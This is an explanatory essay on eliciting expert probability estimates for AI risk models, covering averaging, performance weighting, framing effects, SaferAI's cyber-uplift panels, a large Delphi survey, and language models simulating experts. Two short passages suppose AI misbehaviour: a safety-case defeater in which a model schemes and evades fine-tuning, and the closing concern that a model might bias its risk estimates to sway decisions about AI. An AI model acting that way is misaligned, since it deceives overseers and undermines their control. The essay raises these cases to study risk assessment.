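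Analysts can compare experts' ranges only after accounting for the confidence each expert states. One biologist might give a range of 5 to 30 points with 90% confidence, and another a range of 8 to 20 points with 50% confidence. If the second biologist's uncertainty follows a bell curve, their 90% range would be about 29 points wide, compared with 25 for the first biologist, even though the range they stated is narrower.

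### What averaging can and cannot correct

Averaging experts' estimates helps when they err on both sides of the true value, because their errors partly cancel. If the true value is 10 and two experts guess 6 and 12, they are off by 4 and 2, but their average of 9 is off by 1. If they guess 12 and 16, their average of 14 is off by 4. This equals the average of their individual errors (2 and 6), so no error cancels, and the better expert alone would have been closer.

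Experts can share an error because they have read the same reports, received the same misleading background figure or listened to the same persuasive colleague. A larger panel does not remove this shared error. If every expert overestimates by 4 for a shared reason and also has an individual error that is typically about 5 in either direction, one expert will typically be off by 6.4, the average of four experts by 4.7, and the average of a hundred by just over 4. Adding more experts would hardly reduce the error further.

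The type of average also matters, especially for small probabilities. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and another at 10%, the arithmetic average is 5.5%, but the geometric average, the square root of the product, is about 3.2%. A framework that forbids release when the risk is 5% or higher would forbid it using the arithmetic average and allow it using the geometric average.

The arithmetic average is appropriate when one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. The geometric average treats the two estimates as too low and too high by the same factor, so for 1% and 10% it gives about 3.2%. The two averages differ more when one expert disagrees strongly with the rest. If nine experts say 0.01% and a tenth says 10%, the arithmetic average is about 1%, and almost all of it comes from the tenth expert. The geometric average is about 0.02%, so the tenth expert's warning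 has little effect. Analysts should therefore choose the rule before they see the estimates, and report the individual answers as well.

Averaging the endpoints of experts' ranges can hide their disagreement. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, give the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which is just as narrow as the original ranges and contains only values that both experts consider very unlikely. It is safer to average the probabilities that the experts assign to each value. About half of the combined probability then lies between 0 and 1 and about half between 10 and 11, so the disagreement remains visible.

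Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, reviewed evidence from several disciplines on expert judgements of safety risk. They concluded that good elicitation technique and the use of several experts can improve estimates, but found no evidence that processing the estimates with fuzzy algorithms, neural networks or other complicated methods works better than simply combining them.

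### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Averaging experts' estimates equally gives a careless expert as much influence as a careful one. Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the "classical model" in the late 1980s to avoid this. Analysts mix the questions they care about with calibration questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analysts do or soon will. A volcanologist, for example, might estimate unpublished measurements from past eruptions. The analysts then weight each expert's estimates by their performance on the calibration questions.

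For each question, the expert gives three values, which they believe the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Over ten questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about nine true answers between the outer values, split evenly around the middle one. The expert's *statistical accuracy* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would deviate from this pattern at least as much by chance. If one true answer falls below the expert's range, one falls above it and four fall within it on each side of the middle value, the score is about 0.83. If three fall below the range, three above it and two within it on each side, the score is about 0.002.

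*Informativeness* measures how concentrated an expert's probabilities are, compared with spreading them evenly over all the values under consideration. The weight is the product of the two scores:

weight = statistical accuracy × informativeness

Analysts divide each weight by the sum of all the weights, then take the weighted average of the experts' probabilities. If the first expert above has an informativeness of 1 and the second, who gives much narrower ranges, has an informativeness of 3, their weights are 0.83 and 0.006, so the second expert receives less than 1% of the total weight. Narrow ranges rarely make up for poor calibration, because the best and worst experts on a panel generally differ in statistical accuracy by a factor of 10,000 or more.

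Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies conducted since 2006. The studies involved 516 experts and covered subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Cooke and colleagues set performance weights for the experts using 80% of each study's calibration questions, then scored the combined estimates on the rest. Performance weights gave a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The advantage came from narrower estimates. Mean statistical accuracy on the test questions was somewhat lower with performance weighting (0.43) than with equal weighting (0.54).

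The weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues set the weights using every possible subset of 13 questions. Only eight experts received weight in any trial, and seven of them received no weight in some trials and all of it in others. The results therefore support the method in general more than they support any one set of weights.

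Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were due to chance. They shuffled the answers within each panel a thousand times to create imaginary experts, whose results should resemble the real panel's if chance explained the differences. In 42 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was above the median of the shuffled results, which would happen by chance about twice in ten million attempts. Some experts are therefore persistently better than others at stating their uncertainty, at least about questions like the calibration questions.

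The psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe doubt that this skill carries over to the questions that matter. As Rae and Alexander summarise the dispute, Bolger and Rowe argue that success on the calibration questions depends largely on skill at expressing probabilities, so a person who knows little about the subject but recognises their ignorance could outscore an overconfident leading specialist. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration and not knowledge, and sees no reason why good calibration on some questions should not extend to others.

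The 49 studies partly address the objection, because the weights worked on questions that the analysts had not used to set them. But these were still calibration questions, with answers that the analysts could check. An expert who is well calibrated about last year's ransomware payments may not be well calibrated about attacks with an AI system that nobody has built. The further the real question is from anything measurable, the more Cooke's reply depends on the assumption that calibration carries over. Equal weighting assumes instead that the differences between experts are not worth measuring.

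### How wording changes the answers

Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for numerical probabilities because experts interpret them differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves "likely" for a probability of at least 66%, but an expert not using that definition might mean 55% or 90%. Two experts can agree that an attack is "likely" even though their estimates differ enough to change a decision, or argue about the word while having the same number in mind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about "significantly". If analysts predict that AI will significantly increase damage from cybercrime, almost any increase can count as a success, whereas a prediction that damage will rise tenfold can be shown to be wrong.

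Numbers in a question can cause anchoring, in which people's estimates stay too close to a figure they have just seen. A facilitator who first asks whether the probability of an attack is above or below 50% will tend to get higher estimates than one who asks whether it is above or below 1%. Anchoring is one reason to collect experts' estimates privately before showing them what others said. But some figures are hard to leave out. To estimate how much AI adds to a risk, experts need to know the risk without AI, and an error in that baseline can bias all their answers in the same direction.

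A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by describing the same thing differently. For example, the chance that an attack succeeds and the chance that the defenders stop it must add up to 100%. If half of a panel puts the chance of stopping the attack at 70%, which implies a 30% chance of success, and the other half puts the chance of success at 45%, the wording may have shifted the result by 15 percentage points. Randomly assigning panel members to the two wordings can test for this effect, as in a survey, but a small panel would reveal only a large effect.

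Even unbiased experts may interpret the same question differently. "How likely is a cyberattack with AI?" does not specify who attacks whom, by when, what counts as success or how much the AI has to contribute. A well-specified question defines all of these but covers only a narrow part of the risk.

### Two panels and one benchmark

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, ran into several of these problems in a pilot study. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) wanted to turn scores on a test of AI systems into the probability of real harm. They chose one step of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group creates malware and gets it running on the company's systems. Professional forecasters had estimated that such a group would succeed 25% of the time without AI.

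The test was Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles taken from competitions. The time the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle is a rough measure of its difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles with times ranging from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that were the hardest puzzle its AI system could solve.

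Of 20 people invited, 11 accepted and nine attended the two-hour online workshop. The researchers split them into two panels. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make private estimates, five for discussion and two and a half to revise their estimates. The combined results suggested that the AI models of late 2024 raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

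The upper range is wide mainly because the panels disagreed. Members of Panel A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so an AI system that can solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Members of Panel B argued that real attacks are messier than neat, isolated puzzles, and that using AI well is itself a rare skill.

| Fourth puzzle | Before discussion | After discussion |
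|---|---|---|
| Panel A, three experts | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Panel B, two experts | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Discussion brought the estimates within each panel closer together but widened the gap between the panels' averages from about 18 percentage points to 25. Anyone who had seen only one panel would have taken its agreement as a sign of reliability. With only five people, though, the difference between panels could be due to chance in who was assigned to which.

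Few experts remained by the fourth puzzle because two had left after an hour and the researchers had excluded two others who had misread the question. The rest did not always interpret the question the same way. Some wondered whether the AI system could solve the puzzle once or every time, and whether it needed several attempts. Others asked how well defended the company was and how long the criminals had. Some participants also said that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty had inclined them to raise their estimate each time. Randomizing the order would have shown how much of the rise it caused.

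During the workshop, an expert in Panel B lowered their estimate for the easiest puzzle from 75% to 30% after the discussion. Everyone else had first given between 25% and 35%. The expert may have cleared up a misunderstanding, which would be a success for the method, or given in to the group, which would be a failure. The published table includes no reasons from this expert, so it is impossible to tell which happened.

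### From one step to a whole attack

Later in 2025, SaferAI and co-authors from other organisations extended the method to complete attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from simple phishing to espionage by a major state. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the elicitation, and nine took part. Because the work was so demanding, these experts covered only one scenario, and the researchers used language models to simulate experts for the other eight.

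The human panel's scenario was ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. A criminal group breaks in through a weakness in a public website, copies and encrypts the company's data, and demands payment. The researchers calculated the expected damage per year by multiplying four kinds of risk factor: the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each attempts in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does.

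An attack has to get through a series of steps, and the experts estimated the chance of success at each one, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded. Without AI, the six steps assessed had chances of about 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and 30%, which multiply to about 3.3%. If AI added 10 percentage points to each, the product would be about 9.1%, nearly three times as much. Small disagreements about individual steps can therefore lead to large disagreements about the whole attack, and a small shared bias can lead to a large error.

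Each expert assessed ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, giving 50 sets of estimates. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, a level of confidence and a written reason. The experts made their estimates alone, met in an online workshop moderated by skilled forecasters, and then estimated again. A process like this takes weeks or months. To limit the work, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time.

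#### Mapping benchmark scores to risk factors

The researchers linked each risk factor to one of two benchmarks. They used Cybench mainly for factors that involve cryptography or creative use of tools. For factors closer to breaking into real systems, they used BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers combined four rankings by a language model and had a security expert check part of the result. As in the pilot, the experts then estimated each factor for an AI system that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

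Real AI systems do not solve tasks strictly from easiest to hardest. The best system on BountyBench at the time had solved five tasks, which the researchers ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. These ranks add up to 113, which is between the sum of the numbers from 1 to 14 (105) and the sum from 1 to 15 (120), so the researchers treated the system as if it had solved the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

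The human panel had not assessed the 14th task, so the researchers used the next easier task that the panel had assessed. They describe this task as 13th in the ranking, but their own list of selected tasks ranks it 16th, above the cut-off. If the list is correct, the researchers would have used the third-ranked task under their rule, and their estimate of the current risk would probably have been lower. Readers can find this discrepancy because the researchers published the ranking and the rule.

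For some estimates, the link between benchmark and harm was weak from the start. The experts disagreed strongly about the final step, in which the victim pays, because many found it hard to infer skill at negotiating a ransom from skill at security puzzles. On the number of criminal groups, some argued that the main obstacle for newcomers is being accepted by an established ransomware operation, rather than anything technical. One such operation had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin.

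#### Turning ranges into a distribution of damage

For each estimate, the researchers fitted a curve showing how probable the expert considered every possible value. They used beta distributions for probabilities, because these stay between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For quantities such as the number of attackers, they used a related curve called a PERT distribution. It has a lowest possible value *a*, a most probable value *m* and a highest possible value *b*, and its mean is

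(*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

The researchers took the expert's best guess as *m* and chose *a* and *b* so that the curve fitted the stated range and confidence. With *a* = 200, *m* = 300 and *b* = 1,000 criminal groups, the mean is 400, which is above the best guess because the expert thinks the number could be far higher but not far lower. Multiplying everyone's best guesses would lose this information.

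They then combined the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. In each of many runs, the computer picked one of the experts at random, with equal chances, drew a random value for every factor from that expert's curves, and calculated the yearly damage. The results show how probable different levels of damage are, given what the experts believe.

Taking all the values in a run from the same expert preserves the connections between that expert's opinions. If one expert thinks that AI will double both the number of attacks and the damage per attack, and another expects no change, total damage either quadruples or stays the same, which averages 2.5 times the original. Mixing the two experts' answers would also produce runs in which only one factor doubles. The average would then fall to 2.25, and fourfold and unchanged totals would both be rarer. Each expert was equally likely to be chosen for a run,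 so one who had misunderstood part of the task influenced the result as much as anyone else.

#### What the spread means

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI system became more capable. This may reflect real uncertainty about what such a system could do. It may also be partly because probability estimates can differ by at most 100 percentage points, while estimates of damage have no upper limit.

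A few answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, which would imply that AI makes criminals much less effective. The expert had apparently overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same answer for all five levels of ability. Either might have had a reason for their answer.

Murray and colleagues calculated a "coherence to consensus" score to test whether experts knew when their estimates were far from the group's. Each expert's score is the rank correlation, across their estimates, between the width of their range and the distance of their best guess from the group's average. A score near 1 means the expert gave the widest ranges where they disagreed most with the group, and a score near 0 means the two were unrelated. The nine experts scored between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38.

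Murray and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that an expert adjusts their uncertainty sensibly, since disagreement with well-informed colleagues is a reason for doubt. They add that the score does not measure accuracy, because the whole group could be far from the truth. An expert can also score low because they know something the others don't and are right to be confident. The score cannot reveal that an expert is overconfident about everything, because it depends only on the order of the widths and would be the same if the expert made every range ten times narrower.

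Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no data exist that could directly show how much a given benchmark score adds to the number of attacks or the damage. They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, and hope that publishing them will let other experts say precisely where they disagree. The arguments about ransom negotiation and entry to criminal groups are the sort of result they hope for, and remain useful even if every number changes.

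### What 272 experts believe about 24 risks

A much larger Delphi study covered a far wider range of risks in far less detail. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk from AI, including discrimination, fraud, weapons and loss of human control. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. In the second and third rounds, participants saw how others had answered and why, and could revise their own answers.

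Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. This lets them express uncertainty that a single rating would hide. An expert might assign 10 points to minor harm, 40 to substantial, 35 to severe and 15 to catastrophic. The levels are scored from 1 for negligible to 5 for catastrophic, so the mean severity would be 3.55, and the probability of catastrophic harm would be 15%.

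"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. Participants considered two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. The table lists the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

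| Risk | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

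Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five of them: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. It was at least 5% for all 24.

Saeri and colleagues caution that these figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The intervals in the table show only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, so they are not evidence of calibration either. A larger panel would narrow them without removing any error that most of the experts share. The experts may well have shared a bias, since people who worry about AI are more likely to answer surveys about its risks, and participants rated the risks they work on.

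The definition of catastrophe also affects the results. During testing, the researchers raised its lower limit for financial losses from $10 billion to $100 billion, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. They left the upper limit of "severe" at $10 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits no level. The examples within a level also differ greatly in how harmful they are. Saeri and colleagues point out that lasting authoritarian rule over the world might be closer to a hundred million deaths than to one million. If two experts both answered 15%, one may have been thinking of a financial loss and the other of the end of democracy.

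The researchers considered describing the mitigations in the scenarios more precisely, for instance as a share of national income, but feared that the number would anchor the experts' answers. They kept the description short and accepted that experts may have imagined quite different policies. When participants assumed mitigations, expected severity fell for all 24 risks, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. This uniform drop could mean that experts think most risks are about equally easy to reduce. It could also come from the framing, because anyone asked about the same risk with and without sensible precautions will expect to give a lower answer when precautions are assumed.

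The ranking also depends on the question. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th by expected severity but eighth when all participants chose the three risks that concerned them most. No more than 27% of participants chose any single risk. The mean severities of the five risks in the table range from 3.44 to 3.49, so their exact order means very little.

One way to test a set of probabilities is to calculate what they imply together. If 18 catastrophes were independent and each had a 10% chance of occurring within five years, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. The chance of one or more occurring would be at least 85%, since participants rated several of the risks well above 10%. Few participants would probably have accepted that figure.

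However, the calculation is not warranted, because the categories overlap. If someone used AI to design a biological weapon and killed a million people, the event could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities, and perhaps also under competition if a developer had rushed the system's release. At the opposite extreme from independence, every catastrophe in the other categories would also count in the first, and the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. The separate answers are compatible with any chance from 21.5% upwards. They also come from different groups of experts, so they do not describe any one person's beliefs.

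Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability and warn against inferring it. A future study could ask each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe from AI of any kind. A consistent answer would be at least as high as that expert's highest probability for a single risk and no higher than the sum of their probabilities for all the risks. The facilitator could return any answer outside those limits to the expert in the next round.

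## Language models in place of human experts

Several research groups have tried using language models in place of human experts, because human panels are slow and expensive. SaferAI's human panel had time to consider only one of nine kinds of cyberattack. A three-round Delphi study typically lasts three to four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour, according to Lorenz and Fritz's *Scalable Delphi* (2026). By the time such a panel reports on an AI system, the developer may have replaced the system. The researchers give a language model the questions and background material that a human panel would get, and tell it to answer as a particular kind of specialist. Lorenz and Fritz reran SaferAI's ransomware elicitation this way in about eleven minutes, for $11.

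*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance compared sources of estimates for risk models. Experts in the field at risk offer the most valid estimates, but few also know enough about AI. Professional forecasters can match specialists on some questions, though participants doubted this would hold for something as technical as how much an AI system helps with one step of a cyberattack. Some participants were uneasy about using language models to simulate experts, because the approach is new and has little evidence behind it, but there was strong interest in testing it. Jackson and colleagues add that policymakers may distrust such estimates even if they are accurate.

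### Fifty simulated forecasters

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to estimate probabilities for the defeaters in a safety case about cyberattacks. One defeater was that developers have a financial reason not to shut down a dangerous system. The researchers ran 50 copies of the model and assigned them 40 roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They set a high "temperature", which makes a model's output more random, so that the copies' answers would differ.

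In each round, every copy gave a probability. If the standard deviation of the 50 answers was below 10 percentage points, the program stopped. Otherwise it sent all the copies a summary of the answers and asked again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed less from round to round.

The researchers first tried this on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions had all appeared after the model's training data ended and had since been answered. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the people on Metaculus, even though the people had more information because they made their forecasts just before each question closed, which could be more than six months after the training data ended.

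However, the simulated panel also gave less extreme probabilities, and cautious answers can improve calibration without being more useful. If four of ten events happen, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated. One who says 90% for the four that happen and 10% for the six that don't is off by 10 points in both groups, but is much more useful for making decisions. The result suggests that the panel did not overstate its confidence on these questions, but not that it was better than people at predicting which events would happen.

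A hundred questions are also too few to measure calibration precisely. If they fall evenly into ten groups by stated probability, each group has only ten questions. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the chance that exactly seven out of ten events given a 70% probability will happen is only about one in four.

Barrett and colleagues took the test as preliminary support for using the method on safety cases, and ran the panel ten times on each of eight defeaters. Seven received average probabilities between 62% and 73%, while the eighth, that a model schemes and gets around fine-tuning, received 19%. The seven cover topics as different as undisclosed attacks and biased evaluators, so their similar figures may partly reflect the panel's tendency to give moderate answers. Three of the seven are worded to claim only that something "may" happen. Such a claim is true even if the chance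 is 5%, so it is unclear what a probability of 71% would measure.

The averages varied little between runs, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as a strength, but a procedure can give nearly the same answer each time and still be inaccurate.

The weighting has a similar weakness. Each copy's weight is the inverse of the standard deviation of its answers across rounds. Suppose two copies misread the question in the first round. One keeps making the mistake and answers 30%, 31% and 30%. The other corrects it after the first round and answers 30%, 60% and 60%. The first copy gets 30 times the weight of the second. Cooke's performance weights avoid this because they depend on questions whose answers the analysts can check.

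If all the copies share an error, no weighting of their answers can remove it. Giving the copies different roles does little to prevent shared errors, so fifty roles on one model are much closer to one independent opinion than to fifty. Lorenz and Fritz compared the effects of changing the role and changing the model, using two larger models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. First estimates differed by an average of 2.4 points between roles on the same model and 4.8 points between models given the same role. After the panels received feedback, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

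Disagreement within a simulated panel may still be a useful warning. Barrett and colleagues found that the copies tended to disagree more on questions the panel got wrong, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Close agreement is less useful as a sign that the panel is right, because copies of one model will also agree when they have all learned the same mistake.

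### A simulated panel beside a human one

Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, to make estimates for the eight kinds of attack that their human panel did not cover, prompting it with descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists. They had the model go through the steps needed to solve a benchmark task, then give a first estimate, analyse the range and give a final estimate. They used only one round because a second had made little difference in early experiments. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

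The researchers also ran the simulated panel on the ransomware scenario, which allowed a direct comparison with the nine human experts. The panel's probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%.

The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it seems, because both panels started from the same figures for attacks without AI. Suppose a step succeeds 60% of the time without AI. If the human experts expect 66% with AI and the simulated experts expect 62%, their estimates are about 6% apart, but the humans expect three times as much uplift. If an attack requires six such steps, the human estimates would raise its chance of success by 77%, and the simulated ones by 22%.

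The differences in individual quantities also multiply when total damage is calculated. If the number of groups, the attacks per group and the damage per attack were each 60% lower, total damage would be about a sixteenth as large. In the comparison, the human experts expected a much larger increase in total risk than the simulated experts did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated estimates may be systematically too low, which matters most for the eight scenarios that have no human estimates to check them against.

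The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. This may reflect real agreement, or five descriptions given to one model may produce less variety than nine people. The widths of the simulated experts' ranges were less reliable than the human experts' in indicating how far each estimate was from the group's average.

Some of the simulated estimates fell as the AI system became more capable. The prompt stated that the system could solve the named task and all easier ones, so a harder task should never have led to a lower estimate. Researchers can detect this inconsistency without knowing the true risk. The model may have reacted to how relevant the named task seemed to the attack, or the ranking of tasks by difficulty may have been wrong. The human estimates rose more steadily, but the experts had seen all the tasks together, which may have nudged them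 to raise their answers each time.

In two of the other scenarios, the simulated estimates implied that attacks did less damage with the AI systems of 2025 than with no AI. The model's written reasons included "operational friction", meaning that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. However, part of the drop came from the ranges the simulated experts gave. In the earlier PERT example, the most probable value was 300 criminal groups, but the long upper range raised the mean to 400. If a simulated expert raises the most probable value to 320 but gives a narrow range of 250 to 390, the mean falls to 320 and the calculated risk drops by a fifth.

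### Testing simulated experts on known answers

Lorenz and Fritz looked for tests that any reliable estimator should pass, even when the true value is unknown. They took the published success rates of AI systems on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and had five simulated experts estimate it from the others. Panels using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. The average of the other results was off by 12 to 20 points.

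An estimator should also get worse when it loses relevant information. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions of the AI systems and benchmarks, the estimates hardly tracked the true results on one benchmark and did not track them at all on the other two. Restoring the systems' names recovered most of the accuracy, so the panels were using what the models had learned about those systems. They were probably not just repeating memorised scores, because the errors were about three to four times as large when the researchers asked the models to recall scores on one of the benchmarks without giving them any other results.

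These are good results, but the task is much easier than estimating the risk of an attack. On two of the benchmarks, the panels could see the scores of about 20 similar systems. There is no comparable data on how many criminals different AI systems have attracted to ransomware. On the largest benchmark, the panels made their biggest errors when the hidden system had outperformed every system they could see. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

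The researchers then reran SaferAI's pilot study, in which two human panels had estimated how much AI would help criminals to create malware. The panels' estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Panel A's by only 5.0 points, so they differed from Panel B's by at least 11.6. If Panel B was right, the close match with Panel A counts against the model. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from Panel A's by 12.8 points and were generally higher.

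The simulated and human panels differed most on a puzzle called "Unbreakable", where the models estimated a 51% to 61% chance of success and the human panels 30% to 39%. Experts in the original study noticed that human teams took a long time to solve this puzzle for reasons other than its technical difficulty. The models may have taken the long solving time to mean that any AI system able to solve the puzzle must be very capable. If so, the solving time misled the models, and the human experts were right to discount it.

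In a rerun of the larger ransomware study, the simulated panels' estimates were again close to the human medians for probabilities but not for quantities. The table gives the final medians for an AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task.

| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attacks per group per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

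Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attacks a year from the human medians, 8,400 from GPT-5.1 and 157,500 from Claude Opus 4.1. The models' written reasons did not explain the gap between their estimates, since both mentioned the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. In the comparison by Murray and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates were lower than the human panel's. The direction of the difference therefore depends on the model, so analysts cannot correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

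One disagreement between the simulated and human experts came from the wording. According to the background sheet, 30% of victims pay and those who pay lose $550,000 on average, but the question asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. Four of the five simulated experts on each panel started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. Feedback made the disagreement worse on the Claude panel, where the one simulated expert that had answered $575,000 dropped to $275,000 after feedback showed its answer was an outlier.

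Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to ask only about victims who pay, and the starting estimates came within 6% of $550,000. Because they did this after seeing the human answers, the new agreement is not an independent test. A better reason to prefer the human reading is that SaferAI's model already includes the chance that a victim pays as a separate step, so using $165,000 would double-count the victims who refuse to pay. This can be worked out from the model's structure without the human panel's answers.

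The case also shows that simulated experts' written reasons can be incomplete. In its reasons, the Claude panel mentioned only "modest increases" and the like. The researchers found the $165,000 starting point in the longer reasoning the model produced before answering.

### Predicting which research proposals experts prefer

Some judgements in a safety assessment are about quality, such as whether a planned experiment would reveal a danger. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models make these judgements the way experienced AI safety researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote research proposals, and researchers scored them from 1 to 5. For each question the proposals addressed, four researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

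Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points and limited how often each proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

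The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers in 60% of the pairs. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, and almost all the models were statistically close to chance. If 20 models had answered by tossing a coin, the best would have reached 60% about half the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

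These results are evidence against using these models in place of safety researchers on such questions. The filtering strengthens that evidence, because the test keeps the pairs on which people agree most easily. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the best model wrote little before answering and could not search the web. More effort might change the scores of both.

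A low score also may not mean poor judgement, because the test treats the researchers' preferences as correct. A model would lose a point for rejecting a proposal the researchers liked, even if that proposal would fail in the laboratory. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring research skill on experimental results. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, a model designed a series of experiments, a separate program ran them, and the model drew conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same result, though the 95% interval for its advantage was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

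The two tests measure different skills, so the results do not contradict each other. A model can be good at choosing the next experiment when it can learn from the last one, but still be poor at predicting which proposal a researcher will like. Only the second test could have shown that a model was better than the experts.

### What agreement with experts can establish

Agreement with human experts is evidence that a simulated panel is accurate only to the extent that the experts are accurate, and nobody has measured how accurate experts are about catastrophic risks from AI. Suppose the company's chat assistant gives novices 25 percentage points of uplift, and a human panel estimates 12. Judged by agreement with the human panel, a simulated panel that estimates 11 would succeed and one that estimates 24 would fail, even though 24 is much closer to the truth.

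Agreement between a language model and a human expert is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who have studied a problem independently. The model was trained on much of the literature the expert has read, and perhaps on the expert's own earlier estimates. If that literature underestimates a danger, both may repeat the mistake.

Jackson and colleagues also raise a problem of circularity, since the estimates come from the same kind of AI system whose risks they are meant to measure. A more capable model might recognise that its answers will affect decisions about AI and bias them to influence those decisions. None of the comparisons described here would rule this out, because a model could answer accurately on benchmarks and ransomware while biasing its estimates of the risks from systems like itself.

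Reproducibility makes some of these problems easier to find, though it does not solve them. Analysts can put a question to a simulated panel hundreds of times in different wordings, which would exhaust human experts. The confusion over ransoms suggests a modest use for this: before convening a human panel, researchers could test the questions on several different models and rewrite any whose answers reflect more than one interpretation. They could also check for estimates that fall when they should rise.

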